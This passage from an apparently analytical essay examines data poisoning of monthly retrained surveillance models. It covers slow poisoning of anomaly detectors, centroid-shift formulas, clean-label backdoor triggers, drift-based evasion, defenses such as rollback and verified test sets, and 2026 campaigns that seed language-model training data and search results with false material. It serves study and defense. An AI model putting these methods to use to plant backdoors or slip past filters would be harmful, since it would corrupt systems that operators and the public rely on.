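Most of the experiments described so far involve a single training run. A surveillance system that retrains every month for ten years goes through 120. Each time, the operator refits the filter on records that earlier versions let through, so poison that passes one month affects what counts as normal the next. Honest behavior also changes over those years. The filter has to change with it, and an attacker can try to make poison look like part of that change.

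Repeated retraining can also help the defender. Zhao and colleagues suggest that continually updated models resist traditional poisoning better than models trained once, and Souly and colleagues found that training on enough clean data can gradually remove a backdoor. But Zhao and colleagues list poison spread over many learning cycles as a subject for future research, and few defenses are available to test against it. According to *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025), most standard defenses assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned, which makes them unsuitable for models that learn from one batch after another.

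### Poisoning a network monitor week by week

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies slow poisoning of a system that monitors traffic on a large computer network. The monitor works much like the low-rank projection filter described earlier, and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic lies outside the main directions of variation. The attacker wants to flood part of the network later without setting off the alarm. They send extra traffic along the same route while the monitor is learning, so that it treats large swings there as normal.

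Before poisoning, the monitor missed 3.67% of simulated floods. After one week of poisoning that raised average traffic by 10%, it missed 28% if the attacker could see traffic on only one link, and 38% if they could see the whole network.

The researchers then spread the poison over several weeks. The monitor retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding whatever it had flagged. When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the monitor missed half of all floods after three weeks. The attacker would have had to raise traffic by about 18% to reach the same miss rate in a single week.

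Discarding flagged traffic hardly helped. With weekly growth of 1%, 2% or 5%, the monitor rejected only about 5% of the poison each week. At 15%, it rejected more at first, but after a month it had trained on so much poison that its rejection rate fell to the same level.

Rubinstein and colleagues built a replacement, also called Antidote, that measures variation by medians. For the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the standard deviation is about 1.4 and the median distance from the middle reading is 1. If an attacker changes the 14 to 100, the standard deviation rises to about 35, but the median distance is still 1. A few extreme readings therefore can't make the monitor treat large swings as normal.

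Antidote performed nearly as well as the original on clean traffic and missed about half as many floods after one week of poisoning. The difference was larger against slow poisoning. When the poison grew by 2% a week, the original missed more than half of the floods after ten weeks, while Antidote missed fewer than 20%. At 5% and 15% growth, the attacks on Antidote peaked after a few weeks and then weakened, because it rejected more of the poison as the amount increased. The slowest attacks grew more effective for longer, though their effect also seemed to level off.

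The attackers had designed their poison for the original monitor, so the researchers didn't know whether another kind would defeat Antidote. The tests of slow poisoning also used simulated traffic whose normal pattern never changed. The researchers had six months of real traffic, but the original monitor often performed poorly on it even without an attack because the traffic changed so much from week to week, a problem that a surveillance system would face all the time.

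### How far an attacker can move the center

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much an attacker can gain by repeatedly attacking a filter that, like the class-center filter described earlier, accepts any record within a distance r of the average. The attacker tries to shift the average by adding records just inside that distance, always on the same side.

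Suppose the operator re-estimates the center c every month. The honest records always average zero, and the filter accepts all of them. A share ε of the records is poison, placed at distance r from the current center. Then:

new center = (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × (c + r)

The center stops moving when the new value equals the old one, which happens at:

c = εr / (1 − ε)

With 1% poison, the center settles about 0.01r from where it started, and with 50% it settles r away. Kloft and Laskov prove the same limit for a filter that updates after every record. An attacker with a small share of the data gains almost nothing by continuing after the first month. At 1% poison, the first month moves the center by 0.01r, and all later months together add about 0.0001r.

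This limit no longer holds once the filter begins to reject honest records. Say that the honest records lie evenly between −r and r. When the center has moved to c, the filter rejects the honest records on the far side, a share c/2r of them. The rest average c/2, so they pull the center back by only half the distance it has moved, and there are fewer of them to do it. The center now settles where the attacker's pull equals the honest one:

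ε × r = (1 − ε) × (1 − c/2r) × c/2

The right-hand side is largest at c = r, where it can balance a poison rate of at most 20%, so at any higher rate the center never stops moving.

| Attacker's share | Center settles at, if the filter accepts all honest records | Center settles at, if it rejects those outside the radius | Honest records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01r | 0.02r | 1% |
| 5% | 0.05r | 0.11r | 6% |
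| 10% | 0.11r | 0.25r | 13% |
| 15% | 0.18r | 0.46r | 23% |
| 25% | 0.33r | Never | Eventually all |
| 50% | r | Never | Eventually all |

After 13 monthly updates with 25% poison, the filter rejects every honest record and accepts only the attacker's. The exact figures depend on how the honest records are distributed, but any filter that learns only from what it accepts could fail this way.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false alarm rate. If it rises above a limit α, the system reloads a safe earlier version and stops updating. The average shift then can't exceed:

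r × [ε + α(1 − ε)] / [(1 − ε)(1 − α)]

They found a limit of 0.5% workable. With 10% poison, this limit keeps the shift to about 0.12r, rather than the 0.25r in the table. But measuring false alarms requires records known to be honest, so the operator again needs a trusted set.

The theory predicted experimental results well. Kloft and Laskov trained the filter on real requests to a web server and calculated what share of the traffic an attacker would have to supply before the filter accepted each of 20 known exploits. The required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. They then simulated an attack using one exploit with a predicted threshold of about 15%. The attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

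In the worked case, 0.1% of the month's records are poisoned, so the center of the whole dataset would barely move. An operator who fits a separate center for each class is more exposed. If all 100 poisoned records are among 1,000 posts labeled "threatening", the attacker controls 10% of that class. The limit on the center's movement also offers no protection against clean-label poison that already passes, because the attacker has no need to move the filter.

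The network monitor was easier to move than these formulas might imply. One likely reason is that it learned from variance. Variance grows with the square of a reading's distance from the average, so large swings had an outsized effect.

### Change that nobody planned

The calculations above assume that the average of honest records never changes, but in practice the data drift. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which behaviors stay the same but become more or less common, from concept drift, in which the behaviors themselves change. An increase in posts about candidates before an election is an example of data drift. Concept drift occurs if, for example, protesters start using the name of a dessert to mean a demonstration. The word may appear no more often than before, so a program that counts words would not detect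 the change, but a model that treats the word as harmless would now be wrong.

Real change in the data can also be abrupt, gradual or recurring, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) explains. An attacker can imitate any of these patterns. A hundred accounts that begin using a new phrase in the same month might be spreading slang or planting a trigger.

Operators often run software that raises an alarm when the data or the model's errors change. *Online AutoML* (2026) reports a test of one such detector on poisoned data from networks of internet-connected devices. Very few of the alarms coincided with poisoning, so an operator who treated every alarm as an attack would usually have been wrong.

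Drift also makes it hard to choose which records to keep, because the records most useful for updating a model are the ones that least resemble its old data, and an outlier filter discards those. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a system that instead scores new software files by how far they have drifted from the training data and adds the most drifted ones to the next training set. A human analyst also examines the 500 most drifted files each month, out of about 4,100 in one collection and 6,200 in another.

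The attacker in this study uses clean-label poison, submitting harmless programs that carry a trigger. In the larger collection, 100 of these files were enough to make the retrained classifier accept 87% to 100% of malware carrying the same trigger, depending on the trigger's design.

To succeed completely, the malware also has to stay out of the 500 files that the analyst examines, and more poison sometimes made this harder. One type of drift detector compresses each file into a short list of numbers from which it must be able to reconstruct the file. There is little room near the center of the harmless files, so when many similar poisoned files arrive, the detector spreads them out to tell them apart. Files with the trigger then end up further from the center and look more drifted, so an attacker who adds a lot of poison may draw attention to the trigger.

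That protection depends on the analyst. Without one, the system could automatically block the 500 files that had drifted most, but that would block 8% to 12% of all the files it received, including many legitimate ones.

### Strict filters and loose ones

Suppose a group of people changes how it writes, so that its posts now lie 2r from the old center. A filter with radius r rejects all of them. The filter learns only from the posts it accepts, so it rejects them again next month, and the model never learns the new way of writing. The operator can widen the radius to 3r to let these posts in, but the attacker's maximum shift, εr/(1 − ε), is proportional to the radius, so it also triples.

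Memory involves the same choice. A filter that averages every record it has ever received is hard to move, because each new record counts for less. Kloft and Laskov compare this with a filter that keeps a fixed number of records, n, and removes an old one for each new one. For an attacker who controls all the incoming data and wants to move the center by d times the radius:

poisoned records needed if the filter keeps everything ≥ n × (e^d − 1)

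poisoned records needed if it keeps only n = n × d

With n = 1,000 and d = 3, the attacker needs at least 19,000 records in the first case and 3,000 in the second. But a filter that never discards old data adapts just as slowly when honest people change their behavior. After ten years, a month of new behavior would make up less than 1% of its average.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, show that the trade-off also affects the model itself. They study training methods that fit each new batch of data while penalizing the model for moving away from its previous version. In simplified form, the new parameters w minimize:

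average loss on the new data + (h/2) × ‖w − w_previous‖²

A large h keeps the model almost fixed, while a small h lets it change freely to fit the new data. Hu and Duan ask whether any way of setting this penalty guarantees that the model eventually learns the right answer. Their results depend on how often the attacker strikes, how strong the attacks are, and whether the poison shifts the data in a consistent direction or only adds noise around the truth.

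| Attack | Can the right penalty guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| Poison in a fixed fraction of all batches, limited in strength, shifting the data | No |
| Poison in a fixed fraction of all batches, unlimited in strength | No |
| Poison in only a few batches, unlimited in strength | Yes |
| Poison in a fixed fraction of all batches, limited in strength, noise only | Yes |

The first row is closest to the case of people under surveillance, who can send in slanted records every month. This case has no guarantee because the poison can be statistically indistinguishable from an honest shift. When it is, a penalty that keeps out the poison also prevents the model from learning.

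The third row applies to an attacker who poisons the data a few times and then stops. Even these attacks are hard to identify, because a month's data that change the model a lot may be poisoned, or may be clean data correcting the effects of earlier poison. Hu and Duan's defense compares the last two updates in a way that cancels out the influence of everything before them. If a batch looks poisoned, the defense rejects it and leaves the model unchanged for that month.

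The negative results rule out a guarantee that holds in every case, but some attacks may still fail. The results cover only this family of training methods and an attacker who knows the current model and dataset and aims to make the model worse overall. An operator could get around the problem with information from outside the data, for example by checking whether a new phrase also appears in private messages or in conversations that an attacker had no reason to fake. A person or an automated system would still have to decide which changes are legitimate.

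### Testing, releasing and undoing an update

An operator who can't tell poison from real change by looking at the data can test whether the data make the model worse. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) developed an early version of this check in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, for a filter that an organization might retrain every week. Their attackers sent emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words, which the filter learned to associate with spam. When 1% of its training emails were poisoned, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from it.

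The attack emails were spam, so a person who labeled them correctly would have helped the attacker. But a person looking for poison would probably have noticed an email that contained most of a dictionary.

The defense, called Reject On Negative Impact, trains a small filter with and without each new email and tests both versions on a separate set of emails. If the email makes the results much worse, the operator leaves it out of the training data. Nelson and colleagues used training sets of 20 emails and test sets of 50, and the defense greatly reduced the effect of the attack.

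This check works best when each poisoned record does broad damage by itself. Nelson and colleagues also describe an attack that blocks one specific message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. A well-informed attacker succeeded 90% of the time. The check would probably miss this attack because it can't detect harm to a message that isn't in the test set. Like influence scores, it would also tend to miss a backdoor that depends on many records together. Testing all the records from one account at once would help if the attacker used only a few accounts, and it would avoid retraining the model for every record.

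Testing the whole update at once solves the problem of records that work together, but average accuracy is a poor way to find a targeted backdoor. Suppose a backdoor makes a face matcher fail whenever someone wears a certain pair of sunglasses, and one picture in 100,000 shows them:

largest change in average error = 1 / 100,000 = 0.001 percentage points

A test set of 10,000 pictures would probably contain no such picture. The score of a 95% accurate model also varies by chance by about 0.2 percentage points between test sets of that size, more than 200 times the effect of the backdoor. A much larger test set would reduce this variation, but the operator would still need to know which rare errors mattered.

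The operator can keep a fixed list of test cases that every version of the model must get right, such as the faces of its most wanted people in ordinary clothes. This catches targeted errors on people on the list but not on anyone else, and it misses a backdoor unless one of the test pictures happens to include the trigger.

A fixed set of test cases can reveal slow poisoning that a comparison with last month's model would miss. If each monthly version is allowed to be up to half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, the model can lose six points in a year without failing a check. Comparing every version with the same original baseline prevents this. But the test cases go out of date. A word in a post that was harmless two years ago may since have become a code word, and a model that has correctly learned the new meaning would fail the old test.

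**Staged release.** The operator can run a new version on a few cameras, or alongside the old version without acting on its answers, before using it everywhere. Kloft and Laskov similarly suggest holding back training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate. A trial would catch broad damage and sudden changes in how many people the system flags. It would miss a backdoor if nobody used the trigger during the trial, and the attacker has good reason to wait until the trial ends. It would also tend to miss slow poisoning, because each version differs so little from the last.

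If a problem appears after release, the operator can roll back to an earlier version of the model. This works well after a sudden attack, when it is clear which update caused the damage. Slow poisoning may not cause an obvious change in any one month. If it began in March and someone notices in October, the operator has to go back to February's version and lose eight monthly updates. The operator also has to find and remove the poison from the stored data, or the next retraining will bring the problem back.

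Automatic rollback gives an attacker another way to interfere. Under Kloft and Laskov's rule, a high false alarm rate restores the old version and stops further updates. Real change in the data can raise that rate as easily as poisoning can. Someone then has to find out what happened and turn the updates back on. If nobody does, the system keeps using the old version, which may have been the attacker's goal.

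## What happened when people tried to poison automated systems

Most of the attacks described so far were laboratory attacks in which researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. Outside the laboratory, people have altered their photographs, filed false reports and posted nonsense for AI companies to collect. The campaigns below met many of the obstacles that people trying to sabotage a state's surveillance system would face, though none of them had that aim.

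### Altering photographs before posting them

Fawkes and LowKey are free tools that make small changes to a person's photographs before they go online. A facial recognition system that uses the altered photographs should learn the face incorrectly and fail to recognize the person in an ordinary picture, such as one from a street camera. This is clean-label poisoning, because each photograph still carries the right name. People had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021.

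*Fawkes* (2020) reports that its tool gave 100% protection against face recognition from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese service Face++, but says later techniques might undo that protection. It also says the tool would be less useful against police and other agencies with legal access to people's photographs. *LowKey* (2021) says specially built systems may get around its tool too.

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested both tools on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, they treated one celebrity as the user and altered 70% of that person's pictures, which stood for the ones posted online. The system then had to name the person in the other 30%, which were unaltered, by finding the most similar posted picture. An ordinary model got 55% to 77% of these pictures wrong, depending on the tool,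 compared with 8% for people who had altered nothing.

The researchers then defeated the tools in two ways. In the first, the operator runs some public photographs through the tool and trains the model to treat the altered and original versions as the same face. A model trained this way made no more errors on people who used the tools than on anyone else. The operator needs access to the tool, which anyone can get, but doesn't have to know how it works.

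In the second, the operator waits for newer models. MagFace, a face-recognition method published in March 2021, resisted Fawkes although nobody had designed it to. LowKey fooled MagFace, but it failed against a model the researchers built from CLIP, an OpenAI image model released in the same month as LowKey.

The operator of a facial recognition system can defeat altered photographs by waiting for later models, because nobody can change a photograph after the operator has copied it. The operator can try each new model on the saved copy, so the alteration has to fool all of them for as long as the face stays recognizable. A system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognize that person at 30.

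Updating the tool doesn't protect users who altered their earlier photographs with the old version. A stronger version of Fawkes, released in April 2021, fooled one model every time. But when a user had altered half their pictures with the old version and half with the new one, the same model's error rate was only 6%. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, because the operator always responds last.

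Even a perfect tool would have come too late for most people. A single unaltered picture online was enough to break the protection in these experiments, and an operator could choose to use only photographs taken before the tools existed. A state also has passport and identity-card photographs. The tests made the operator's task easier by using tidy collections and one attacker at a time, but harder by requiring the system's first guess to be right, when the police might accept a list of 50 candidates.

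### Newer tests of the same tools

Tests since 2024 mostly confirm that the tools have become less effective over time. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) reports results for Fawkes on two commercial services. *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) tested both tools on three open models. Both studies checked whether software could match an altered photograph to the original. This is a harder test for the tools than matching two different pictures of the same person, and it doesn't test poisoning.

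Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) came closer to a self-updating system in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*. Their operator compares new pictures with a gallery of known faces, which at first contains one altered photograph of the target. Whenever it recognizes the target in a new, unaltered picture, it adds that picture to the gallery and searches again.

| Test | Recognized despite Fawkes | Recognized despite LowKey |
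|---|---|---|
| Amazon, altered photo against its original | 81–83% | Not tested |
| Face++, altered photo against its original | 97–98% | Not tested |
| Three open models, altered photo against its original | 52–99.7% | 47–97% |
| Fixed gallery with one altered photo | 39% | 9% |
| Gallery that grows with every match | 99% | 99% |

The last two rows come from a preliminary study of one randomly chosen person, but the difference between them is very large. Earlier sections described how an attacker can exploit a system that learns from whatever it accepts. Here that learning helps the operator, because the first correct match gives the system a true likeness of the person, which leads to more matches. Fan and colleagues also built a tool that varies its alterations from one photograph to the next. It held up considerably better as the gallery grew, so people may still have some chance of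 poisoning these systems.

Lagogiannis and colleagues defend such tools on other grounds, arguing that weak groups rarely get guarantees against strong ones and that a tool can still gain time, provide cover or express protest. They also argue that getting around the alterations takes an analyst's attention, which slows mass surveillance. That may be true of an operator facing many different tools. But a program can run the growing gallery by itself, and the retraining that defeated Fawkes and LowKey required engineers but no human review of the collected photographs.

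Facial recognition gives the operator an unusual advantage because faces change slowly, so old photos stay useful. A system that reads posts can't rely on ten-year-old data and has to keep accepting new records, which people can write with last month's model in mind. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that the advantage also reverses when people change their appearance in front of the camera, because the operator has already committed to a model and people can adapt to it. A backdoor attack partly resembles both situations. Its poison must survive whatever training the operator chooses later, and its trigger must still match the one in the poisoned records.

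### Systems that learn from strangers' feedback

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company apologized, then accidentally put Tay back online on March 30 while testing it. Tay misbehaved again, and Microsoft shut it down.

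Tay's messages were public, so anyone on Twitter could see the problem, and people switched the system off. Tay is weak evidence about training data, because some of its worst messages came from users who told it to repeat their words. Updating so quickly was still a weakness, since monthly updates would have given Microsoft time to read what people were teaching the chatbot.

Gmail's spam filter has learned from strangers for much longer and still works. *The War Against Spam*, by Google's Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" automatically feed into a reputation score for each message's source. The filter immediately labels mail from sources with very low scores as spam.

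Most users rarely report spam, however. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it could enter the training data as legitimate mail. Taylor and colleagues chose training messages using rules of thumb meant to avoid this as far as possible.

Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on abuse prevention at Google, describes at least four large campaigns of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't say whether a person or a program noticed the campaigns, whether the fix was automatic, or how much the filter changed.

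A program can run most of the defenses Bursztein recommends, such as contribution limits, trial runs and fixed test cases. Bursztein also advises companies to have a way to halt the system while they repair it, and to know whom to call.

A state that invited people to report suspicious neighbors and trained a model on the reports would have Gmail's problem, because its informants would supply the labels. Bursztein warns that people will use any feedback channel to attack innocent targets, as when 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. He advises checking reports against other evidence before penalizing anyone. A police force that skipped this step would arrest the wrong people, and if those arrests became labels for the next version of the model, it would learn to treat the false reports as true.

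### The 2026 campaigns against training data

More recently, opponents of AI have tried to damage language models through the web pages that AI companies collect. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement that hopes to make future models too unreliable to trust.

The Poison Fountain project began in January 2026. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it supplies links that website owners can hide in their pages. Programs that collect training data follow the links and receive computer code full of logic errors and other bugs. A source in the project told *The Register* that its members work for major US AI companies. If so, they may know more than most attackers about how those companies clean their data.

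Landymore reports no measurements of damage to a model. At launch it was unclear how many sites would take part, or whether AI companies could easily filter out the material. The companies could catch some of it by running the code, and could block the addresses behind the links once they knew them.

News coverage often makes such campaigns sound easier than they are. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, warns businesses that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. Souly and colleagues used a similar number in their experiment, 250, but every document trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger. Assorted bugs don't all change a model's behavior in the same way, so a campaign relying on them would probably need far more records to have a noticeable effect.

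The other prominent campaign is a Reddit community that had 46,000 followers seven months after it began, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Its members write false stories in the style of ordinary personal posts, which AI companies value as training text. In one coordinated effort, they posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. For some time afterwards, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo reported Trump as dead when people asked.

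Almost any reviewer would have rejected these posts. One gave Vice President JD Vance's age as 205 and cited an article written in red crayon. A language-model judge would probably have caught that too, so the mistake is stronger evidence of a missing check than of a need for human review. Reddit told AdNews that it uses moderators, bans and language models against coordinated fake behavior, but had left this community alone because the posts were clearly satire. An operator that collects posts from a platform therefore can't assume the platform has removed everything false.

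### Poisoned training and poisoned search

The false report of Trump's death is poor evidence that anyone poisoned a model's training. When someone asks a question, a search engine with AI summaries looks up pages and gives them to the model as input. A false page can therefore change the answer as soon as the search engine finds it, without changing the model. The error goes away when the page is removed or the search engine stops using it. DuckDuckGo's answer appears to have been corrected, though AdNews doesn't report who noticed the error or how it was fixed.

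Poisoned training data takes effect more slowly than poisoned search results, but the effect lasts longer. The false record has to get through filtering and into the next training run, and the error can then remain after the original page is gone. One way to tell the two apart is to turn off the model's search access and ask again.

Google's search summaries have made similar mistakes. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, describes an invented cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. Google's AI Overviews still presented the cat as real in February. Wilkowski doubts that such tricks amount to resistance, though they easily expose the limits of AI systems.

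The Pravda network is a much larger effort, and it serves a state's interests instead of opposing them. Its roughly 150 websites republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that they publish more than 3 million articles a year. The sites attract few human readers, so the group suspected that they were meant mainly for software that collects text for AI.

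Estimates of the network's effect differ. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to sites in the network. Most of those references were in answers to questions so specific that reliable sources had little information on them.

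The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Neither study isolates an effect on training, since many of the chatbots could search the web and some cited the network's pages directly. Several million articles may have changed what some models learned, but the studies show more clearly that chatbots find the network's pages when little else is available.

A surveillance system is vulnerable to this kind of attack only if it looks things up while it runs, for example by searching the web to build a profile of a suspect. The operator of such a system can block a bad site in minutes without retraining, but only after a person or program notices that the site is bad.

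### What decides whether an attack works

The public record is biased toward attacks that people noticed. A successful backdoor may never be discovered, and a police force that found one would have little reason to announce it. Still, the known cases suggest what an attacker needs.

Attackers got furthest where the operator had no better source to check their data against. Tay's operator had only the bot's conversations to go on, and the rabies posts were about a question that honest writers had no reason to discuss. Fawkes failed partly because the operator could find photos of the same faces elsewhere. An attacker's share of the whole dataset therefore matters less than their share of the data on one person, phrase or event. A few dozen posts might be most of the data on a rare code word in a small language.

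An attacker also needs to know whether the poison is working. Spammers can send messages to their own accounts and check whether the filter marks them as spam. Taylor and colleagues say this is why Gmail didn't sort the spam folder by how strongly the filter suspected each message. People who post altered photographs have no comparable test, because they can't see the model trained on those photographs. To test a backdoor in a police camera, an attacker would have to walk past it and wait to see whether anyone responded.

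Coordination creates a dilemma. A public campaign can recruit thousands of people, but the operator can read its instructions and download its tools. That gives the operator the confirmed examples of poison that a method like SAGE needs. A secret campaign avoids this but depends on everyone staying silent. If each of m participants has a chance q of informing the authorities, then:

chance that at least one informs = 1 − (1 − q)^m

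If q is 2%, a group of 10 has an 18% chance of exposure, and a group of 50 has a 64% chance. Plotters would need 50 people to plant 100 records a month if the operator accepted only two a month from each verified account. Limiting contributions therefore makes a plot harder to staff and harder to keep secret.

Many people won't make the effort to alter their photos even when it is safe. Lagogiannis and colleagues report that few people regularly use tools like Fawkes, partly because the visible changes spoil the picture. The older tools can also take up to 15 minutes per photograph. In a survey of 630 people, respondents generally found the researchers' own filters, which imitate popular Instagram effects, more acceptable. When one unaltered picture is enough to defeat the protection, skipping the tool even occasionally is a serious problem.

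The Reddit community risks very little, while people under a police state may risk prison. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector that recognized altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, and they warn that police might target the people it identifies. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures, the false alarm rate was about 0.2%. At that rate, if only one in 1,000 posted photographs were altered, about two out of three flagged pictures would be unaltered. A cautious police force would want someone to check the results, but a repressive one might accept the errors and frighten more people out of altering their photographs.

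Filters that look like ordinary Instagram effects give users some deniability, since they can claim to like the style. Exiles run less risk than people inside the country, but an operator can exclude them by accepting data only from verified domestic accounts. Then only the people it can most easily punish are able to carry out the attack.

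## Which tasks still need a person

Reading records is the easiest part of a reviewer's job to automate. A program can read all of them every month, and people miss most clean-label poison. But the staff of a retraining pipeline also decide what counts as a correct output, supply verified examples, choose how much clean data to discard to catch more poison, investigate new kinds of attack, and stop the system when something is wrong. An operator that dismisses these staff has to give their other tasks to software or leave them undone.

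### Planted patterns and natural ones

Every filter relies on an assumption about what poison looks like. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this assumption can't come from the data alone, because a trigger is just one more pattern that helps a model predict a label. They added computer-generated hats to cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures was more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" when a hat was added to it. An honest collection might also contain many cats in hats, and the data alone could not be used to tell it from a poisoned one.

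Some triggers exist without anyone planting them. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer". A program that deletes pictures with hats because hats predict "cat" too well would probably also delete pictures with antlers because antlers predict "deer", which would make the model worse at recognizing deer.

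I think the argument is right, though it rests more on examples than on a general proof. Suppose 100 posts use a new phrase and all carry the label "harmless". The phrase could be slang or a backdoor trigger, and the text could be identical either way. Telling which it is requires knowing why people wrote the posts or what the operator wants the model to do with the phrase.

Existing defenses therefore all make assumptions, and each assumption gives the attacker something to violate:

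| Assumption | Defense that relies on it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records form a separate group inside the network | Spectral signatures, activation clustering | The attacker keeps poisoned and clean records mixed |
| The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse | The trigger is a hat |
| Poisoned records don't help the model with clean ones | A method by Jin and colleagues | The poison has correct labels and still teaches the class |
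| Patterns found in many records are enough for an accurate model | Voting among separately trained models | Useful patterns appear in only a few records |

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the dataset. They define strength by what one more example does:

strength at k = average model output with k + 1 examples of the pattern in training − average model output with k examples

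The output here is the model's confidence in the recorded label for other records containing the pattern. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a model a lot with that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes very little. A working backdoor must be strong in this sense at some point as poisoned records are added, because the trigger affects the model's output only after poisoning. If a natural pattern is stronger, an attacker could use that one instead.

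To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each image affected the model's output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another and deleted the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups. Across eight attacks, models without a defense correctly classified 11% to 76% of images carrying the trigger. After the deletion, models classified at least 83% of these images correctly in every case, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two or three percentage points. Activation clustering, by comparison, hardly changed the outcome of the four attacks that used false labels.

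One of the eight attacks initially defeated the method. Poison made up 5% of the data, and even half the dataset contained so many triggered images that adding another made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by examining images they knew to be poisoned, and fixed the problem by training on 30% of the data instead of 50%. They also deleted 20% of the images because they knew this attack used more poison. An operator wouldn't know which images were poisoned or how much poison there was. Software could try several settings automatically, but without known poisoned images it couldn't determine which one had worked.

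### Saying what counts as a correct output

For some tasks, if a defense has to start from an assumption, a person probably needs to supply it only once. For example, what people wear doesn't change who they are, so a program can add hats, earrings and glasses to pictures of known people and check that every new version of a face matcher still recognizes them. This test could find the sunglasses backdoor before anyone used it, if the program tried sunglasses similar enough to the trigger. New attacks don't make the assumption out of date, because it is about faces rather than a particular attack.

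A system that looks for threatening posts has to deal with words that change meaning. When protesters start using the name of a dessert to mean a demonstration, software can probably work out the new meaning from how people use the word elsewhere. But whether people who plan demonstrations are a threat is a policy choice, and a person has to make it at some point. Once written, the policy can last for years, and a language model can apply it to each month's posts.

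A person needs to review cases the policy's writers didn't foresee. Suppose a crowd gathers to mourn a footballer and someone starts a political chant. The model will label posts about it, rightly or wrongly, and the next version will learn from those labels. After a few years, the system may be following a policy that nobody chose. Such cases may come up a few times a year, and software would have to detect that a case is new before it could refer it to a person.

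### Supplying verified examples

Many defenses compare the data with verified records, and some need a large number of them. De-Pois, a method cited by Han and colleagues, assumes by default that someone has verified a fifth of the training data, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrinks to 0.5%. Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, needs only a few dozen verified records, but at least one of them must be a confirmed poison.

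Software can produce some of these examples itself. An operator can attack its own system by planting records with known triggers and checking how many the filter catches. This gives the operator as many confirmed poisons as it wants and a measured miss rate, but only for attacks somebody has already thought of. Software can also check a label against an outside record, such as a court file or a vehicle register.

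Neither approach determines whether a stranger's innocent-looking post is part of an attack. Han and colleagues expect the answer to come from data forensics, the response to earlier incidents, and inspection by experts or crowds. An operator with no staff would have to automate that work.

### Deciding how much data to lose

Han and colleagues say cleaning should stop the attack, keep the model accurate, and discard few records. These goals conflict. In their tests on backdoors, the one rival method that blocked attacks much better than SAGE discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50%.

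A program can easily try several thresholds and measure how accuracy changes. It can't measure how much unknown poison each threshold misses, and it can't tell how much the operator minds. Suppose a strict filter loses 5,000 clean records a month and a loose one loses 1,000, and the strict one lowers the chance of a successful attack from 10% a month to 2%. The strict filter is worth using if:

cost of one successful attack > (5,000 − 1,000) / (0.10 − 0.02) = 50,000 clean records

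So the operator has to decide whether a successful attack is worse than losing half a month's data. It probably isn't if the backdoor lets one shoplifter past a camera, but it is if the backdoor hides an assassin. I made up the percentages, and a real operator would also have to guess them because it doesn't know how often attacks happen.

A person can decide once how much losing a record matters, and software can then adjust the threshold each month. But assigning every record the same value hides uneven losses. The lost records may come mostly from one dialect or district, and the operator may care about those records much more than the average suggests.

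### Investigating a new kind of attack

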